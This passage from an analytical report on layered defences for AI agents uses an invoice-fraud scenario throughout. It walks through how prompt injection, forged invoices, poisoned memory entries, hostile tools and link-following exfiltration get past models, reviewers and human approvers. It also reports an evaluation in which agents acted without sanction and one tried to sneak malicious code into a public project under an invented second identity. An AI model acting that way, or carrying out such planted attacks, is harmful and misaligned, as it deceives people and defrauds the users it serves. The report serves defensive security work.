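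| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (auto mode, both stages) | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 8.5% (auto mode, fast filter alone) | 58.9% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The fast filter alone would wrongly block at least one action in almost every 50-action task. Anthropic's second stage removes most of these errors, but it also raises the share of harmful actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions to catch more harmful actions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

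Harmful actions are also rare, so most of the blocks that users notice will be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, auto mode at its March error rates would correctly block 83 of every 100,000 actions and wrongly block about 400. A developer who hears mainly about the mistaken blocks has a strong reason to make the reviewer more lenient.

Letting the agent continue after a block reduces this pressure, because a wrong block then leads to one retry instead of an interruption. The user will still have to step in if a classifier misunderstands a task and blocks every attempt at it. Because of such misunderstandings, three wrong blocks in a row may be more common than if errors were independent, in which case a 0.4% rate would make them extremely rare.

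Retries also give a misguided agent more chances. If each harmful attempt had a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others, at least one of the first three would succeed about 43% of the time. The limit of three consecutive blocks stops a persistent agent only if the classifier misses far fewer than 17% of harmful actions or if its misses tend to fall on the same kinds of action.

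### How carefully people check

Users approve most of what an agent asks to do. Anthropic put the share of Claude Code prompts that users accept at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

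Anthropic tested how attentively people review permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

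This is the best evidence that attention falls over time, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers who saw it early and those who saw it late. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier does better than its customers.

Many people stop reviewing actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's August figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the study behind YoloFS, found that user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports of misuse. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

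*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an approver benefits from better information. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so an approval prompt that shows only this action doesn't reveal that the file contains more than the totals.

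Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
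| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt.

A reviewing model can reduce the number of prompts, but the person may still approve what it passes on. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model allowed eight routine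 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions and approved the rest.

A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They may have wanted some of the actions they approved, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight.

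People caught problems far more often in these two studies than in Anthropic's, where 86.4% approved the dangerous command. The studies used different tasks and participants, but they also differed in how often problems appeared. Half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were harmful and seven of Yan's 18 actions were excessive, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Real users rarely see harmful requests, so Anthropic's result probably better reflects how they behave.

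### Asking only before irreversible actions

If people have limited attention, it makes sense to reserve it for actions that nobody can undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much damage they could do. The software forbids the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. Chrome's pauses follow similar reasoning. Berschadski lists finalising a contract, making a payment and sending a mass email as points where the agent stops. The invoice assistant could read, search and draft without interruption, then ask once before sending the week's payments.

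An agent can also ask less often by having the user approve a whole plan, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as a remedy for fatigue. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people would take this decision more seriously. But approving a plan doesn't cover details the agent learns later, such as an account number in an email.

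Software often can't determine in advance whether an action is reversible. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. It deletes only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another project with different build instructions. Reversibility can also depend on what the user has done so far, since discarding recent changes to a file is harmless if a saved copy exists. Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of the project's version control before commands that could destroy unsaved work.

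A reversible action can also lead to permanent harm. Software that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would let an agent change a supplier's bank details, because the company could change them back. The next payment would then go to the false account, and it would match the records. Many irreversible actions are harmless. Nobody can recall a sent email, but if an assistant asked before every routine reply, its user would soon click "approve" out of habit.

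Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command in a sandbox with no network access instead of predicting its effects. It then records what changed and gives a reviewing model a short report. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the state from before it ran. The researchers paired each of their 102 tasks containing a hidden danger with a version that used the same command but a harmless tool.

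| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With predicted effects, the reviewer prevented most of the harm, but its uncertainty was still high enough that it also blocked most of the harmless commands. Using observed effects eliminated nearly all of these mistaken blocks. The tests did not include attackers who had adapted to Caper, and a tool may behave differently the next time it runs.

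Caper can't test a bank transfer in advance, so an employee has to judge the payment from the request. They are more likely to judge it correctly if the approval prompt is rare, appears when a supplier's account has changed, and shows that the new account number came from an email.

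## What do the layers achieve together, and what do they cost?

Suppose the company has installed all the barriers between the outsider's email and its money, the last of which is an employee who approves a payment. Its assistant runs on a model trained to resist planted instructions. Spreadsheet converters run in an offline sandbox, and a separate service holds the bank key. Anything the assistant remembers from an email stays labeled as untrusted. A program written from the employee's request alone fixes the steps of each task. A payment rule accepts only accounts in the supplier records, which the assistant can't edit, and an employee must approve every change to those records.

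### The invoice attack against every layer

The outsider first sends an email telling the model to pay his account. The model will usually ignore the order, and if it doesn't, the fixed program has no step for an extra payment. He then sends a forged invoice with his own account number. Training helps little here because the invoice contains no instructions to ignore, and the fixed program doesn't stop him because it already includes the payment he wants to redirect. The payment rule blocks it. If he announces a change of bank and waits a month, the memory label marks the new account number as untrusted, and the payment rule would block the payment even without the label. A hostile program in a spreadsheet may run, but it can't reach the accounts or the internet.

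Some frauds get past all the layers. A real supplier can get paid for work it never did, because the account is correct and the amount is plausible. If someone persuades the employee to approve false bank details, every later check will compare the payment with the false account number and allow it.

The table shows the expected effect of removing one layer at a time. These effects are inferred from how each mechanism works, because none of the experiments described so far ran all these layers together.

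| Layer removed | What the outsider gains | What still stands in his way |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Planted instructions fool the model more often | The fixed program and the payment rule |
| Sandbox | A program in a spreadsheet can copy the payroll and send it out | Nothing, because the program makes no tool calls for the other layers to check |
| Memory labels | A false account number returns next month as the assistant's own note | The payment rule |
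| Fixed program | An email can add steps, such as sending him the supplier list | Trained resistance, since the payment rule covers only payments |
| Payment rule | A genuine payment goes to his account | Memory labels if the number came from memory, otherwise nothing |
| Employee's approval | False bank details enter the supplier records | Nothing, because the payment rule relies on those records |

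Without the memory labels, a false email address could still redirect confidential mail. The labels look dispensable here only because this attack aims at a payment. Red teaming has no row in the table because it doesn't block anything during a task, but it can reveal that a layer is weaker than the company thinks.

AISI ran agents in a cyber evaluation with two layers missing in July 2026. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Willison reports that AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a second person to vouch for the code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

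### When two layers fail together

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks jointly miss 1% only if their failures are independent. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second layer instead misses half of the attacks that got past the first, 5% get past both.

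Now suppose the agent and its reviewer are copies of one model, and 8% of attacks use wording that fools this model in any role. At least 8% of attacks will then get past both, although each still misses only 10% when tested separately. Adding a third copy would not bring the figure below 8%.

Different models can share failures too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition on planted instructions, and tried them on the other models. The attacks succeeded 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Contestants had beaten Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0%. If the two models failed independently, an attempt would beat both 0.005% of the time, or once in 20,000 attempts. At the lowest transfer rate, 44%, an attempt would beat both 0.22% of the time, or about once in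 450.

That estimate is rough because it rests on 44 attacks and a reviewer has a different job from an agent. Part of the overlap also exists because many contest entries were too weak to work against any model. But real attackers also vary in skill, and a second layer has to stop the skilled ones.

Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction, and none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Adding a strong model to a weak one therefore helps a great deal, but the reverse helps little.

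Designers can make the layers less likely to fail together by giving them different inputs. Auto mode and Chrome's Critic do this by hiding from the reviewer the text that may have fooled the agent. A payment rule in ordinary code goes further, because persuasive wording has no effect on it. But two such rules will both fail if they rely on the same false supplier record.

### What the non-transferability theorem assumes

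Chu offers a theorem that appears to settle how many layers an agent needs. The April 2026 survey treats its seven parts of an agent system as layers, and Chu claims that a defence at one layer has zero power to detect an attack at another. Let *d* be a defence at layer *i* and *a* an attack at a different layer *j*. Then

Pr(*d* raises an alarm | *a*) = Pr(*d* raises an alarm | no attack).

The proof assumes that the defence is "pure", meaning that its alarm depends only on data from layer *i*, and that the attack is confined to layer *j*, so it does not change the data at layer *i*. The defence therefore receives the same data with or without the attack and raises an alarm equally often. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion nearly restates the assumptions.

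Few important attacks satisfy the second assumption for long. The outsider's false account number enters through the mailbox, is stored in memory and ends up in a payment call. A check on payments can't detect the poisoned entry while it is in memory, but it can catch the payment. Chu's examples of the most dangerous attacks cross several layers, and the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also excludes defences that use data from more than one layer, as TMA-NM does when it compares a payment with the origin of a memory entry.

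Chu concludes that every layer needs its own control, because attackers will choose a layer that has none. That is sensible advice for harm that stays within one layer, such as a program that steals files inside an unprotected computer. But a company doesn't necessarily have to detect every attack where it begins.

### Switching components on and off

The theorem also leaves out what happens when material from several layers meets in the model's context. Han (2026) measured this in *Weighing the Envelope*. In the study, an attacker has already installed a tool that is described as reporting a computer's status but also sends out sensitive files. The attacker has also planted a memory entry stating that the user approved the tool and that it needs no review. The user then asks for an ordinary status check.

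Han tested two text defences that the model reads. The first is a label in the tool's description, with instructions to inspect the tool's code before using it and to refuse if that isn't possible. The second is a statement placed before the memory, saying that past records are unverified and authorise nothing. Han ran five combinations of these elements 20 times on each pairing of three agent programs and three models, for a total of 900 runs.

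Agents called the harmful tool in 90.6% of runs with neither a label nor a planted memory, and in all runs with only the planted memory. The table gives the rates for the other three conditions.

| Condition | All models | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 9.4% | 10.0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Label and planted memory | 61.7% | 16.7% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Label, planted memory and warning about memory | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |

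The label prevented about 90% of the harmful calls when the memory was clean and under 40% when it was poisoned. Someone who tested the label separately and multiplied the rates would have predicted a harmful-call rate of about 10% for the label and poisoned memory together, but the actual rate was 61.7%. DeepSeek would also have looked like the safest model in a test of the label alone, although it did worst when the memory contradicted the label.

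The instruction to inspect the code accounted for most of the label's effect. In a smaller test on Claude Code, agents called the harmful tool in 10.0% of runs with the full label, 86.7% with a label containing only a question about the tool's origin, and 96.7% with meaningless text of the same length.

The label made agents less likely to use even harmless tools. When Han replaced the harmful tool with a harmless one, agents used it in 51.7% of runs with the label, compared with 92.8% without it. They still completed 96.7% of tasks with the label, compared with 98.9% without it, because when they avoided the tool they mostly ran shell commands instead. In a layered system, this could move work from a tool with carefully written rules to a shell with looser ones.

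Task completion fell much further, from 100% to 34.4%, when only the harmful tool could do the job. The attacker received data in 1.7% of runs, down from 100%, but sensitive information still ended up in the conversation or on disk in 76.1% of runs, sometimes because the agent came across it while inspecting the code.

Han never tested the memory warning without the label, so the study can't show the warning's separate effect. The attackers did not adapt to either defence. Han also did not test the label together with sandboxes or permission checks, or measure delay or financial cost. The results therefore show the relative influence of different pieces of text on a model, but give little evidence of how a model's caution combines with external barriers.

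### Lost tasks, time and money

Adding layers compounds the loss of legitimate tasks as well as the protection. If four layers each independently stop 10% of legitimate tasks, the agent completes about 66% of them. The loss is smaller if the layers tend to stop the same tasks.

A second component can also recover work that the first one blocks. FIDES does this by keeping the agent away from data that would trigger a block, Tool-Guard by giving the agent another way to continue, and Caper by giving the reviewer better evidence. A layer that only adds another way to refuse an action doesn't recover any work.

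Even the successful combinations are slower or more expensive than an unprotected agent. Tool-Guard took nearly four times as long, and Soteria cost 2.5 times as much on airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from different tasks and models, so adding or multiplying them would not give the total added time or expense of a full set of layers.

### Two rules for deciding what an agent may combine

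A developer who can't implement every layer can limit which capabilities one agent has at once. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect secrets and send them out, but removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

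The trifecta concerns data theft, so it fits the invoice attack poorly, since the outsider wants money and needs no secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the categories. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

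An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta also lets an agent change its combination partway through. For instance, it can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The invoice assistant needs all three. The company could restrict it to emails from trusted senders, but an outsider may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. Without access to the bank, the assistant couldn't make payments. The remaining option is to have a person approve its actions, but most of Anthropic's testers approved even a dangerous command. Meta lists approval without checking among the ways a design that follows the rule can fail, and says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

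Willison also objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change state as "safe". An agent with those two but no access to private data could still do harm, for example by posting abuse on a public forum. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

The phrase "within a session" leaves a gap for agents with persistent memory. One session could read the outsider's email and save his account number. A later session, with no new untrustworthy input, could then make the payment. Both sessions would satisfy the rule unless the developer counted the memory as an untrustworthy input.

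Removing a power completely is also difficult. Claude's chat product limited its web-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, to stop hostile pages from making it send private data inside an invented address. Willison reports that the researcher Ayush Paul found the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site used Claude's choice of links to extract the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow those links.

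### Who supplies which layer

Few companies build every layer themselves. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the work among five groups.

| Group | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Training against injection, work on memory poisoning and tool safeguards, and an assessment of likely uses |
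| Deployers | Sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, validation of inputs and outputs, and audit logs where appropriate |
| Makers of tools and agent software | Components that developers and deployers can integrate |
| Outside services, such as merchants | Possibly detecting the limits of an agent's authority |
| Users | Choosing what the agent is for and which permissions it has |

This makes the deployer, the company with the invoice assistant, responsible for most of the layers that enforce fixed limits. According to the brief, these layers are also the best suited to conventional security methods. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says a customer's security team should verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

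The division of responsibility is least clear for the agent software. The brief describes this software as the natural place for monitoring and enforcement but assigns its makers no specific duties. It makes model developers responsible for defending against memory poisoning, although the agent software usually decides what to store. A small company would probably buy that software ready-made and could not add memory labels or a fixed-plan interpreter to it. The brief also warns that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" if users click through them. The last safeguard would then depend on users, who are the least able to check what the agent is doing.

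### Training the model or distrusting it

Developers disagree about how much of this structure will still be needed as models improve. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog commentary on Meta's rule, says that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed they could fix prompt injection. After the commissioned test in which no injection got past auto mode, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar joked that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

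Independent evidence gives this side some support. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.05%, which would give an attacker a 39% chance of succeeding within 1,000 emails. Newer models also do better on old attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their benchmark, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But this comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had developed some of those attacks on the older model and none on the newer one.

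Those who treat the model as untrusted answer that low average attack success rates hide attacks that work reliably. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the task as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that training needs to be backed by designs that limit what an agent can do. Adaptive attacks had already beaten the defences that relied on training or detection.

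Some attacks also work without planting any instruction for the model to resist. The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims an 80% success rate for one such attack on auto mode with Claude Opus 5, according to Willison. Claude ran an ordinary-looking program that loaded a hostile file. In a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. The attack needed an agent that could run downloaded code. Rehberger recommends a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials inside.

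Willison accepts that training has made injection much harder, but advises against relying on training where an attack could cause irreversible damage. The evidence supports his advice for the invoice assistant, particularly because a rule on supplier accounts should block little legitimate work when suppliers seldom change banks. An agent that researches unfamiliar sellers and buys from them has no comparable list of accounts to check against. Its owner must either accept frequent requests for approval or depend much more on the model's training.
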